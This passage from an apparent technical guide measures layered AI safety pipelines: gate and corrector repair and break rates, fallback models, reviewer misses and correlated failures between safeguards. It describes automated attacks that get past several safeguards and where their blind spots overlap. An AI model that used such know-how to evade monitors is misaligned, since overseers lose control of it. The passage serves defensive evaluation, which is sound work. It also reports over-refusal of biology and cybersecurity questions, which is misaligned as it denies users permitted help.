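A corrector that repairs 95% of unsafe items and breaks 20% of safe ones handles 87.5% of items properly on a test set that is half unsafe. On the items the gate flags, of which 4% are unsafe, it handles about 81% properly. A corrector that returned everything unchanged would score 50% on the test set and 96% on the flagged items, without repairing anything. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a corrector unless the test set has the same mix of safe and unsafe items as the flagged items. Reporting the repair and break rates separately avoids this problem.

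The gate passes on the 2% of safe items that look most like unsafe ones, such as answers to a nurse's question about lethal doses or a programmer's request to explain a known exploit. A rewriter that leaves recipes and travel plans alone may cut the useful part out of these answers, so a break rate measured on ordinary safe items will probably be too low.

The gate also selects among the unsafe items, since it tends to catch the blatant ones. Whether those are easier to repair depends on the corrector. One that replaces the item with a refusal can handle them easily, but one that rewrites the item may have almost nothing worth keeping.

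### Labelling what the gate flags

The remedy is to measure both rates on items that the gate has actually flagged:

1. Run the gate on real traffic and save each flagged item exactly as the corrector would receive it, along with its score. Before launch, the gate can run silently without triggering any correction.
2. Ask people to label each item safe or unsafe before they see what the corrector did with it.
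3. Run the corrector on the saved items and judge the results.
4. Group the items into bands by gate score. In each band, calculate the repair rate from the unsafe items and the break rate from the safe ones.

The table shows invented results for the 2,088 flagged items in the example.

| Gate score | Unsafe items | Safe items | Repair rate | Break rate | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
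| Just above the threshold | 10 | 1,500 | 90% | 3% | 9 | 45 |
| Middle | 30 | 400 | 90% | 5% | 27 | 20 |
| High | 50 | 98 | 70% | 30% | 35 | 29 |
| All | 90 | 1,998 | 79% | 4.7% | 71 | 94 |

The pooled rates don't show how poorly the corrector does in the high band. Its overall break rate is only 4.7%, which mostly reflects items near the threshold, but it breaks 30% of safe items in the high band. That band also contains 15 of its 19 failed repairs. With the losses used earlier (10 for an escaped unsafe item and 1 for a broken safe one), rewriting the high band gives a total loss of about 179, compared with 98 for refusing all of it.

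Score bands are also useful when the threshold changes. If the team raises it, the rates measured for the remaining bands still apply. If the team lowers it, the corrector receives items from a score range that nobody has labelled, so it's worth labelling some items from just below the current threshold as well.

Measuring the repair rate takes many labels because few flagged items are unsafe. A random sample of 1,000 flagged items would contain only about 43 unsafe ones. If the corrector repaired 41 of them, the true repair rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%. To find more unsafe items, the team can label a larger share of the high-scoring items, where unsafe ones are concentrated, and then weight the results from each score band by its share of real traffic. It can also add unsafe items from past incidents, but only those that the gate flags.

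### A second model that cannot answer "healthy"

A crop insurance project shows how far a stand-alone score can be from the result in use. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a cascade that assesses photographs of maize taken by Kenyan farmers. One model, SentinelNet, scores each picture for damage. Those at or above a threshold go to another model, ExpertNet, which decides whether the cause is drought or weeds. The system reports the crops in the remaining pictures as healthy.

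ExpertNet scored 0.932 on the 2,616 test pictures that really showed damage. The score is F1 averaged over the possible answers, and 1 is perfect. When Hagbe and colleagues ran the whole cascade on all 3,571 test pictures, with the threshold at 0.5, it scored 0.767.

On the damaged crops that SentinelNet sent it, ExpertNet's score for telling drought from weeds was within 0.001 of its stand-alone score. But SentinelNet also sent it 526 of the 955 healthy crops. ExpertNet can only output "drought" or "weeds", so it gave all 526 a damage label, usually weeds. Its break rate was 100%, which a test using only damaged crops could not have detected.

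The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because one covers two possible answers and the other covers three, but the extra answer doesn't explain the fall. With a perfect SentinelNet, every healthy crop would be classified correctly, and ExpertNet's scores of 0.893 for drought and 0.971 for weeds would give a three-way average of 0.955. With the real SentinelNet and a perfect ExpertNet, the average would be only about 0.8, so the gate was the weak stage.

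In one experiment by Hagbe and colleagues, perfect routing left ExpertNet's score unchanged. The score covered only damaged crops, all of which ExpertNet examined regardless of routing, so better routing could not have raised it. Contrary to the conclusion above, they judged from this result that improving ExpertNet would raise the score more than improving SentinelNet would.

The same measure did not show the effect of poor pictures. When the researchers added camera noise to SentinelNet's inputs, the share of healthy crops it passed fell from 46% to 11%, but ExpertNet's reported score did not change. They call this a safe failure because the system misses less damage and uses ExpertNet more often. It is safe for farmers with damaged crops, but 89% of healthy crops would be labelled as damaged.

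They accept false alarms because an expert can review and dismiss them. An agronomist could do this, but ExpertNet can't in this cascade, which ignores its secondary output for telling healthy crops from damaged ones. Letting that output overrule SentinelNet might correct the result for some of the 526 healthy crops, but it would also introduce new misses.

Changing the threshold reduces the problem at the cost of more missed damage:

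| Threshold | Damaged crops missed | Healthy crops labelled as damaged | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 849 | 0.618 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 720 | 0.690 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 526 | 0.767 |
| 0.6 | 178 | 293 | 0.821 |
| 0.7 | 426 | 124 | 0.811 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 avoids 233 false damage labels but misses another 120 damaged crops. That is an improvement only if a missed crop is less than about twice as bad as a false label, and here a miss means that a farmer with real losses gets no payout. The 0.6 threshold has the best score, but it lowers recall from 97.8% to 93.2%, below the 95% minimum that Hagbe and colleagues set as their safety rule.

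Damage appeared in 73% of these pictures, so most of the ones ExpertNet received showed damage. If only 1% of crops had been damaged, with the same recall and false alarm rate, fewer than 2% of the pictures reaching ExpertNet would have shown damage.

### Which errors the corrector removes

Unlike ExpertNet, some correctors can leave an item unchanged. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) built a pipeline with this option for image classifiers and tested it on pictures of pets, skin lesions and prostate tissue.

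An error detector uses the image classifier's class probabilities to flag predictions that are probably wrong. An error-type classifier then sorts the flagged predictions into two kinds. Some confuse classes within a group, such as two types of benign lesion, and the pipeline leaves these unchanged. Others confuse the groups themselves, such as benign and malignant. The study treats these errors as dangerous, and the pipeline replaces each one with the most probable class in the other group.

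The detector's precision was 62% on pets, 67% on skin lesions and 49% on prostate tissue, so about a third to a half of the predictions it flagged were already right. Its recall, calculated from the reported F1 scores, was about 28%, 39% and 10%, respectively. The error-type classifier had been trained only on wrong predictions and had no category for right ones, so a right prediction stayed right only if the classifier misclassified it as a confusion within a group.

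Despite these weaknesses, the number of dangerous errors on skin lesions fell by 34.1%. The two medical tests had very different results, which the totals don't show.

| Error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: benign called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Skin: malignant called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Prostate: benign called malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Prostate: malignant called benign | 136 | 115 |

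On skin lesions, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms about cancer. Missed malignant lesions rose by three, which may be chance. The pipeline is still worth having unless one missed malignant lesion is more than 26 times as bad as one false alarm. But a reader who saw only the 34.1% figure would probably assume that the pipeline caught more cancers. It did catch more on prostate tissue, where 21 of the 24 errors it removed were missed cancers.

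These are net changes, so they don't give the repair and break rates. A simpler approach did nearly as well as the pipeline on skin lesions. The same type of image classifier, trained directly to tell benign from malignant, was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the pipeline and 85.5% for the original classifier.

### Language models as correctors

How well a language model corrects text depends a lot on what it knows about the error beforehand. The earlier result in which GPT-4 lowered its maths score by reviewing its own answers comes from Huang and colleagues' *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They pointed out that some previous experiments in which self-correction helped had used the answer key to decide which answers the model should revise. Self-correction raised GPT-3.5's score on school maths problems from about 76% to 84% with the key,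 but lowered it to about 75% without the key.

When an experiment uses an answer key as the gate, there are no false alarms, so the corrector never receives a right answer. The experiment therefore measures how often the corrector fixes wrong answers but not how often it spoils right ones.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!* (Tyen et al., 2023) tests finding errors and fixing them separately. Even GPT-4 located the first mistake in a chain of reasoning only about half the time, but a model could often fix the mistake when told where it was.

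The earlier studies by Polat, Nilayam and their colleagues show a similar contrast in newer models. These models repaired most flagged errors when they had a reference value to copy, but far fewer when they didn't.

#### Errors in the model's own text

How well a model corrects errors also depends on whether the text is presented as its own or someone else's. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from someone else. Tsui calls this shortfall the self-correction blind spot, and measured it at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Across 14 open models it averaged 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). All these models are now old, and the figure for a current one could be quite different.

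Lack of knowledge can't be the main cause, because the models corrected the same errors in text they hadn't written. They also used more words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "but", when the error came from outside (180% more on one set of maths problems and 74% more on another). Adding "Wait" after the model's faulty text reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less.

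A test of a corrector should therefore present text the same way the pipeline does. Suppose a team pastes faulty replies into a user's message and measures how often the model repairs them. If the live pipeline instead asks the model to continue from its own reply, the repair rate may be much lower. The team could also use this effect by having the pipeline present every flagged reply as someone else's work.

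Adding "Wait" is easy, but a team should measure the break rate before relying on it. Tsui's results concern text that contains an error, while most of the text a safety gate sends to the corrector may be fine. Prompting a model to doubt itself can damage text that was fine, as happened when Polat and colleagues asked models to criticise their own answers.

The wording of the correction prompt raises the same concern. Tyen and colleagues correctly told their models where the mistake was. But if a gate has a precision of 4%, the prompt "this reply is unsafe, fix it" is false about 24 times out of 25. It would be safer to tell the corrector that the reply may be unsafe and let it return the reply unchanged, as the editor in *MemMend* can. Running both prompts on the same labelled items would show how much the wording changes each rate.

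### Fallback models

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its corrector was an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The average hides large differences between subjects. Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A general test of Opus 4.8 would therefore be a poor measure of how well it handled the requests it received.

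#### What the fallback costs safe users

On the graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier, Fable 5's score was about 38 percentage points higher when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions than when refusals counted as failures. If nothing else differed between the two scores, Opus 4.8 correctly answered flagged questions that made up about 38% of the test, and the gate flagged at least that share. A corrector that only refused would have lost all of those correct answers. This matters to developers because Anthropic's programming interface refuses flagged requests unless the customer sets up a fallback.

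On the earlier test of longer tasks, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks when it worked alone and 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The stand-alone score slightly underestimated its performance on the diverted tasks, possibly because Fable 5 had already done part of the work on some of them before the switch.

A cleaner comparison uses the same underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable's stricter safeguards probably account for most of the five-point difference, although some of it could be noise.

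Scoring one request at a time can understate the damage from a false alarm. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger the safeguards again because it is still in the conversation. One false alarm early in a long session can therefore affect every later answer, so a fair break rate would count those answers too.

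#### Whether the fallback makes unsafe requests safe

A fallback model can answer an unsafe request, so the repair rate depends on how much its answer would help an attacker. Anthropic's launch tests of the cybersecurity safeguards don't measure this, because Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests. For most users, those requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The tests show that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on attack tasks when flagged requests were blocked.

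Opus 4.8 is less capable and has its own safeguards, but attacks against it succeeded more than half the time in the automated test described earlier. To measure the repair rate, testers would have to send the flagged harmful requests to Opus 4.8 and compare its answers with what an attacker could already get elsewhere.

#### Retuning the gate

Anthropic has since narrowed its safeguards, cutting biology fallbacks by 85%. This mostly benefits people with harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

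This changes the corrector's work a lot. Suppose 1,000 biology fallbacks used to include 50 unsafe requests, and the update removes 850 safe ones. Then the share of unsafe requests rises from 5% to 33%. The remaining safe requests come mainly from researchers instead of people asking about their blood tests. An older model that explains blood tests well may be much less useful for designing a drug, so the break rate could rise even though far fewer people are affected.

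Cybersecurity interventions fell by roughly 60%, partly because Anthropic changed its policy and now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Those requests used to count as unsafe, so the figure overstates how much the detector improved. The safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, according to the Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1.

The corrector has also changed for biology requests, which now fall back to Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. A more capable fallback should break fewer safe requests, but it may also give more help with unsafe ones. Replacing the fallback therefore requires measuring both rates again.

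### Human reviewers

Human reviewers' error rates also change with the mix of cases. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a target object. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

A gate helps here by raising the share of unsafe items that reviewers see. In the example at the start of this section, the share rises from 0.1% of all traffic to about 4% of the review queue, which is still far below the 50% that a training exercise might use. If reviewers missed 30% of the 90 unsafe items in the queue rather than 7%, they would catch 63 instead of about 84, and the pipeline would let through 37 of the original 100 unsafe items instead of 16.

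Some of the misses in the laboratory were slips. People who had pressed "nothing there" many times in a row sometimes pressed it again before they could stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that the extra misses on rare targets largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last response. An undo button is an easy precaution for a review tool, but it may not be enough. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms that showed cancer to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with about 12% when half the cases they read showed cancer.

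Frequent false alarms also make people less willing to act. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. When most alarms were false, they ignored most of them, including some real ones. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right because many alerts were irrelevant, so the override rate alone doesn't measure how many real dangers clinicians dismissed.

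Reading flagged conversations differs from searching pictures or answering alarms, so a safety team needs its own figures. In airport security, software adds images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of some bags and records whether the screener notices. A safety team can similarly add items with known labels to the review queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. It can then measure the repair rate on the unsafe items and the break rate on safe items that resemble them. Adding unsafe items makes them less rare, which may reduce misses, so the team should either keep adding them at the same rate after the test or expect reviewers to do somewhat worse.

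## Checking whether the stages fail on the same cases

Two detectors that each miss 10% of unsafe items might miss the same items or entirely different ones, and testing them separately would give the same scores either way. The formulas for chains and parallel layers assumed a middle case, in which an unsafe item that one detector misses is as likely as any other to get past the next. Real detectors often violate this assumption. Two stages are dependent if they fail on the same items more or less often than they would by chance, and dependence can multiply the number of unsafe items that escape.

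### How overlap changes the totals

If two parallel layers each miss 10% of unsafe items independently, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. To allow for dependence, let X₁ equal 1 when the first layer misses an item and 0 when it catches it, and define X₂ in the same way for the second layer. Both layers miss an item when X₁X₂ = 1. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. For a layer with miss rate m, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), so:

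joint miss rate = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to safeguards for language models. In the example, each standard deviation is 0.3, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percentage points, to the joint miss rate, raising it from 1% to 3.7%. The second layer still catches 90% of all unsafe items, but only 63% of those the first layer missed.

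When nobody has measured the correlation between the two layers' misses, their miss rates only set limits on the combined miss rate. At best, the layers never miss the same item, so nothing gets past both. At worst, they miss exactly the same items, and the combined miss rate stays at 10%. If the layers have different miss rates, the worst case is the smaller of the two.

The effect reverses in an escalation chain, where an unsafe item escapes if either stage misses it. Fewer items escape when both stages miss the same ones than when they miss different ones. The overlap term is the same size but now adds to joint recall, raising it from 0.81 to 0.837, within a possible range of 0.80 to 0.90.

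Agreement about safe items matters too. The table uses the same 100,000 items as before, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and two detectors, each with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate.

| Overlap in errors | Parallel: unsafe missed | Parallel: safe flagged | Chain: unsafe missed | Chain: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,960 | 200 | 0 |
| As chance predicts | 10 | 3,920 | 190 | 40 |
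| Correlation of 0.3 | 37 | 3,338 | 163 | 622 |
| Complete | 100 | 1,980 | 100 | 1,980 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the chain catches 27 more unsafe items than independence predicts but also flags 582 more safe ones. Even a weak correlation matters when false alarms are rare. In the earlier case where the second detector flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms, the correlation was only 0.18.

The same arithmetic applies when the gate's detector runs again after correction. In the earlier example, the corrector returned 45 failed repairs and 1,881 intact safe items that the gate had flagged by mistake. Suppose the corrector barely changes the text, and the detector's two results correlate at 0.3 on both safe and unsafe items. The second run then catches 93% of the failed repairs, slightly more than the 90% assumed before. But it also flags 31% of the intact safe items instead of 2%, so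 refusing everything it flags would block about 590 safe items to stop 42 unsafe ones.

A correlation can also understate how much the layers' failures overlap. If one layer misses 5% of unsafe items and another misses 20%, the correlation can't exceed 0.46, even when the second layer misses everything the first one misses. Teams should therefore report the joint miss rate alongside the correlation.

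With three or more layers, pairwise correlations don't determine the joint miss rate. Three layers that each miss 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, could jointly miss anything from 0% to 3.7%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two pools of models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often every model is wrong at once.

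### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Software engineers encountered dependent failures when they tried to improve reliability by writing the same program several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. Advocates of the method expected independently written programs to fail independently.

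Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

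Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 we would expect from their separate failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

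Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that the program was small, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited their own experiment, in which different programs seldom contained identical faults. Another objection was that when a majority of the programs fail, they do harm only if they produce the same wrong answer.

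In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They found no test of independence in their critics' papers. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, did test it and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. Even if a majority of programs fail in different ways, the system still gives no correct output. The question of whether failures differ hardly arises for safety detectors, because they only flag or pass, and an attack that two detectors miss for unrelated reasons still gets through.

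Knight and Leveson limited their result to the one program they studied, and never claimed that redundancy was useless. Individual versions of it failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while groups of three with majority voting failed on 0.004%.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even when their authors never influence one another. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs:

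joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the second is the excess, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. A low failure rate therefore doesn't imply independence, since a few hard inputs among many easy ones still give θ some variance.

The same model can produce the 3.7% in the earlier example. Suppose that 73% of unsafe items are so blatant that both detectors always catch them, and that each detector has a 37% chance of missing each remaining item. Each detector then misses 10% of all unsafe items (27% × 37%), and 3.7% get past both (27% × 37% × 37%). Neither detector affects the other, and their misses are independent within each group. The correlation of 0.3 comes entirely from mixing easy items with hard ones.

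Eckhardt and Lee used an invented distribution of input difficulty in which the average program failed on about two inputs in 10,000. With majority voting, getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but 17 under their model. They also found that adding programs can make the system less reliable, because if 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a larger vote is more likely to get it wrong too. Adding parallel layers can't reduce recall like this, because one flag is enough, but adding voters to a majority-vote gate can.

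These results describe pairs of programs drawn at random from one population. A designer can do better by choosing detectors that tend to miss different kinds of attack. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that Littlewood and Miller extended the model and argued that deliberately different development methods may improve reliability. If each method has its own difficulty function, the excess is the covariance between the two functions, which can be negative. For example, half the attacks on a system might use a rare language and the other half might hide instructions in computer code. A detector that misses 20% of the first kind and none of the second misses 10% overall, as does a detector with the opposite weakness, but the two together miss none.

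Improving the detectors can make them more likely to fail on the same cases. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. A safety team faces a similar risk if it retrains every layer on the same collection of successful attacks. Each layer gets better, but the attacks it still misses may be ones that the other layers miss too.

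#### Common-cause factors

Hardware engineers often use a simpler model, in which a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once. This share is called the beta factor. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In a safety pipeline, the common cause might be a file reader that drops part of a document before any detector sees it.

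If each layer misses 10% of items and 30% of those misses have a common cause, two layers jointly miss about 3.5%. Adding more layers never brings the joint miss rate below 3%. The model is therefore useful for showing when redundancy has stopped helping and the common cause needs fixing. Its weakness is that it uses one number for every kind of item. Eckhardt and Lee made the same objection to using a single correlation coefficient, because the chance that programs fail together varies with the input.

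Both models still need data, which may be impossible to obtain when the required reliability is extremely high. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software.

### Running the same check again

A designer with only one good checker may want to run it several times. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a system that returns an answer only if each of k checks accepts it. A wrong answer must pass every check to be returned, so the checks act as parallel layers.

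Han gives each wrong answer its own miss probability, α, which is the chance that it passes a check. α is close to 0 for obvious errors, while other errors pass almost every time. The share of wrong answers that survive k checks is the average of αᵏ. If α were the same for every wrong answer, each new check would remove the same share of the remaining errors.

In Han's main example, half the answers are wrong at the start, a single check misses 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between two checks' misses is 0.3. The survivor counts below follow from Han's formula, assuming for now that the checks never reject a right answer.

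| Checks | Wrong answers left per 1,000, if independent | Wrong answers left, with correlation | Chance that the last check misses an error that reaches it | Returned answers that are right: predicted if independent | Returned answers that are right: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
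| 5 | 2 | 49 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | less than 1 | 18 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check removes most of the obvious errors, so the errors that reach each later check are harder to detect. By the fifth check, the checker has already missed the remaining errors four times, and it misses three in four of them again. An operator who assumed that the five checks fail independently would expect 0.2% of returned answers to be wrong, but the true share is 4.7%, about 20 times as high.

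If the checks fail independently, each extra check leaves 30% of the remaining errors, so the number of surviving errors falls exponentially. When α varies, the number falls roughly as a power of the number of checks. In this example, once there are many checks, doubling them cuts the errors to about a third.

Repeated checks help less if the checker has a blind spot, a kind of error it misses every time. Suppose half the answers are wrong at the start and 10% of those fall in the blind spot. Even an unlimited number of checks would leave 50 blind-spot errors for every 500 right answers, so reliability can't exceed about 91%.

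All these figures come from calculation and simulation. Han tested the estimation method on synthetic data and had not yet applied it to real checkers. The theory treats the checks as interchangeable, which fits repeated calls to one model better than a mixture of different detectors. But whatever the exact numbers, if some errors are harder to catch than others, the errors that get past a check will be harder to catch than average.

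#### When more checks do harm

Real checks also reject right answers, and these rejections accumulate. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of right answers on average and 30% of wrong ones, and the rates again vary between items. The share of returned answers that are right rises from 69% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after 20. The independence formula predicts almost 100%.

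An extra check helps only if it accepts the surviving right answers more often than the surviving wrong ones. At the fifth check, the acceptance rates are 75.0% for right answers and 74.2% for wrong ones, so it barely helps. At the sixth, they are 76.5% and 77.7%, and from then on each check removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

These percentages count only the answers that the system returns, which makes sense if it can keep generating answers until one passes. If a safety pipeline instead refuses a request after one rejection, its evaluation should also count the good answers it withholds, and five checks would withhold 82% of them. If withholding a good answer were as bad as letting a wrong one through, one check would be better than two. The best number of checks, like the best threshold, depends on the loss assigned to each kind of error.

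### Measuring the overlap

The most direct way to measure dependence is to run every stage on the same labelled items and count how often they fail together.

1. Collect unsafe items that the real system has received or produced. Run every stage on every item, including those that a stage would never see in normal operation.
2. Record a catch or a miss for each stage, and count the items that all the stages miss.
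3. Compare that count with the one that independence predicts, both overall and within each category of item.
4. Run each stage at least twice on the same items, if its verdicts can vary.
5. Repeat the count for false alarms, using safe items.

Suppose a team runs two layers on 400 unsafe items, and each layer misses 40. If the misses were independent, the team would expect both layers to miss about four of the same items. If it finds 15 of these joint misses, the joint miss rate is 3.75%, the correlation between the layers' misses is about 0.31, and the second layer has caught 25 of the 40 items that the first one missed. With so few joint misses, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 6%, but it is unlikely to be the 1% expected under independence.

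Someone should read the 15 joint misses before drawing conclusions. If a labeller has mistakenly marked a harmless item as unsafe, every good detector will appear to miss it, and a few such labels can create much of the apparent overlap. Splitting the results by category also helps. If most of the joint misses are in one language, the team knows the next layer has to cover that language.

#### Asking the same stage twice

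Han shows that two verdicts per item are enough to estimate how strongly a checker's repeated misses correlate. If m is the miss rate for a single verdict and d is the share of unsafe items missed both times:

correlation = (d − m²) / (m(1 − m))

If a detector misses 30% of items on each run and 15.3% on both runs, the correlation between its misses is (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.3. In Han's simulation, two verdicts on each item gave an estimate of 0.274 when the true value was 0.30. A detector that always gives the same verdict on the same item has a correlation of 1, so running it again catches no additional cases.

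This figure is also a baseline for judging a second detector. If two detectors have similar miss rates, and their misses overlap as much as those from repeated runs of one of them, the second detector adds little more than a rerun would.

Identifying blind spots takes far more repetitions. Han simulated one checker that always missed 10% of the errors and another that missed the same 10% with a probability of 97%. The two were hard to tell apart with five verdicts per item, and the difference became clear only with 50. It matters because the second checker would eventually catch those errors if run enough times, while the first never would.

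#### Using the system's own errors

The test items should be errors made by the system that the pipeline protects, because a checker may be poor at spotting the mistakes its own model tends to make even if it is good at spotting unfamiliar ones. Tsui found that models often overlook errors in their own text, which is one reason to expect this.

Past incidents are useful test cases for a proposed new parallel layer, whose value depends on how many of the existing stages' misses it catches. They can't be used to measure the miss rates of the existing stages, because they include only items those stages missed.

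#### Interpreting a high correlation

Correlated failures don't by themselves show that safeguards share weaknesses, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements illustrate. They placed seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B, and ran automated attacks on each, using 100 harmful behaviours. When they attacked the model twice with no safeguards, the results of the two runs correlated at 0.62. Excluding a strong guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair of safeguards exceeded the no-safeguard baseline by more than the experiment could reliably detect.

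Most of the correlation arose because some behaviours were easier to elicit from the model than others. Adjusting for this difference in difficulty removed 71% of the pairwise correlation. Eckhardt and Lee described much the same pattern. Overlapping failures still weaken the pipeline whatever their cause, but the remedy may be to make the model more resistant to the attacks that succeed most easily, rather than to replace one of the safeguards.

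In those attacks, each safeguard faced prompts tailored to defeat it, so the results don't give the joint miss rate for a single prompt. When the researchers ran all the safeguards on the same 800 prompts, two of them had a correlation of 1. Neither had blocked anything, so both passed on exactly what the unprotected model produced. A run with no safeguards reveals this. Without it, the two inactive safeguards would have looked like two that share a blind spot.

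Combining the separate results also overestimated how well the safeguards work together. Without the guard model, 47% of behaviours got past all six remaining safeguards when each was tested against its own attack, but 57% did when the six ran together. Part of the difficulty is that some safeguards change the prompt or reply that the others check.

Overlap also depends on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attempts from one automated attack and 19% from another, even though the second had about a thirtieth of the first's search budget. A team therefore has to measure the overlap separately for each kind of attack it expects. A very strong stage misses so few items that its correlation with other stages is almost impossible to estimate.

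### How far language models share their errors

Many pipelines use language models from different companies as checkers, in the hope that they'll make different mistakes. Recent measurements suggest that their mistakes often overlap heavily, although most of these measurements used factual questions rather than unsafe content.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems that all of them had attempted. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Because the count is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote or routing rule that picks one of the models' answers can get those 17 problems right.

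Using different providers lowered the correlation between errors only a little. Among 15 of the models, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families on a broad mix of questions, and at 0.40 within and 0.38 between on a harder test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. Replacing a weak checker with a strong one may therefore lower the miss rate but make the remaining misses overlap more with those of other strong models.

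*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1–0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Han cites a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Voting works less well when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that many of the high-risk errors made by groups of three medical models were unanimous,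 so a rule that sends a case to a doctor when the models disagree would not have caught them.

#### What reduces the overlap

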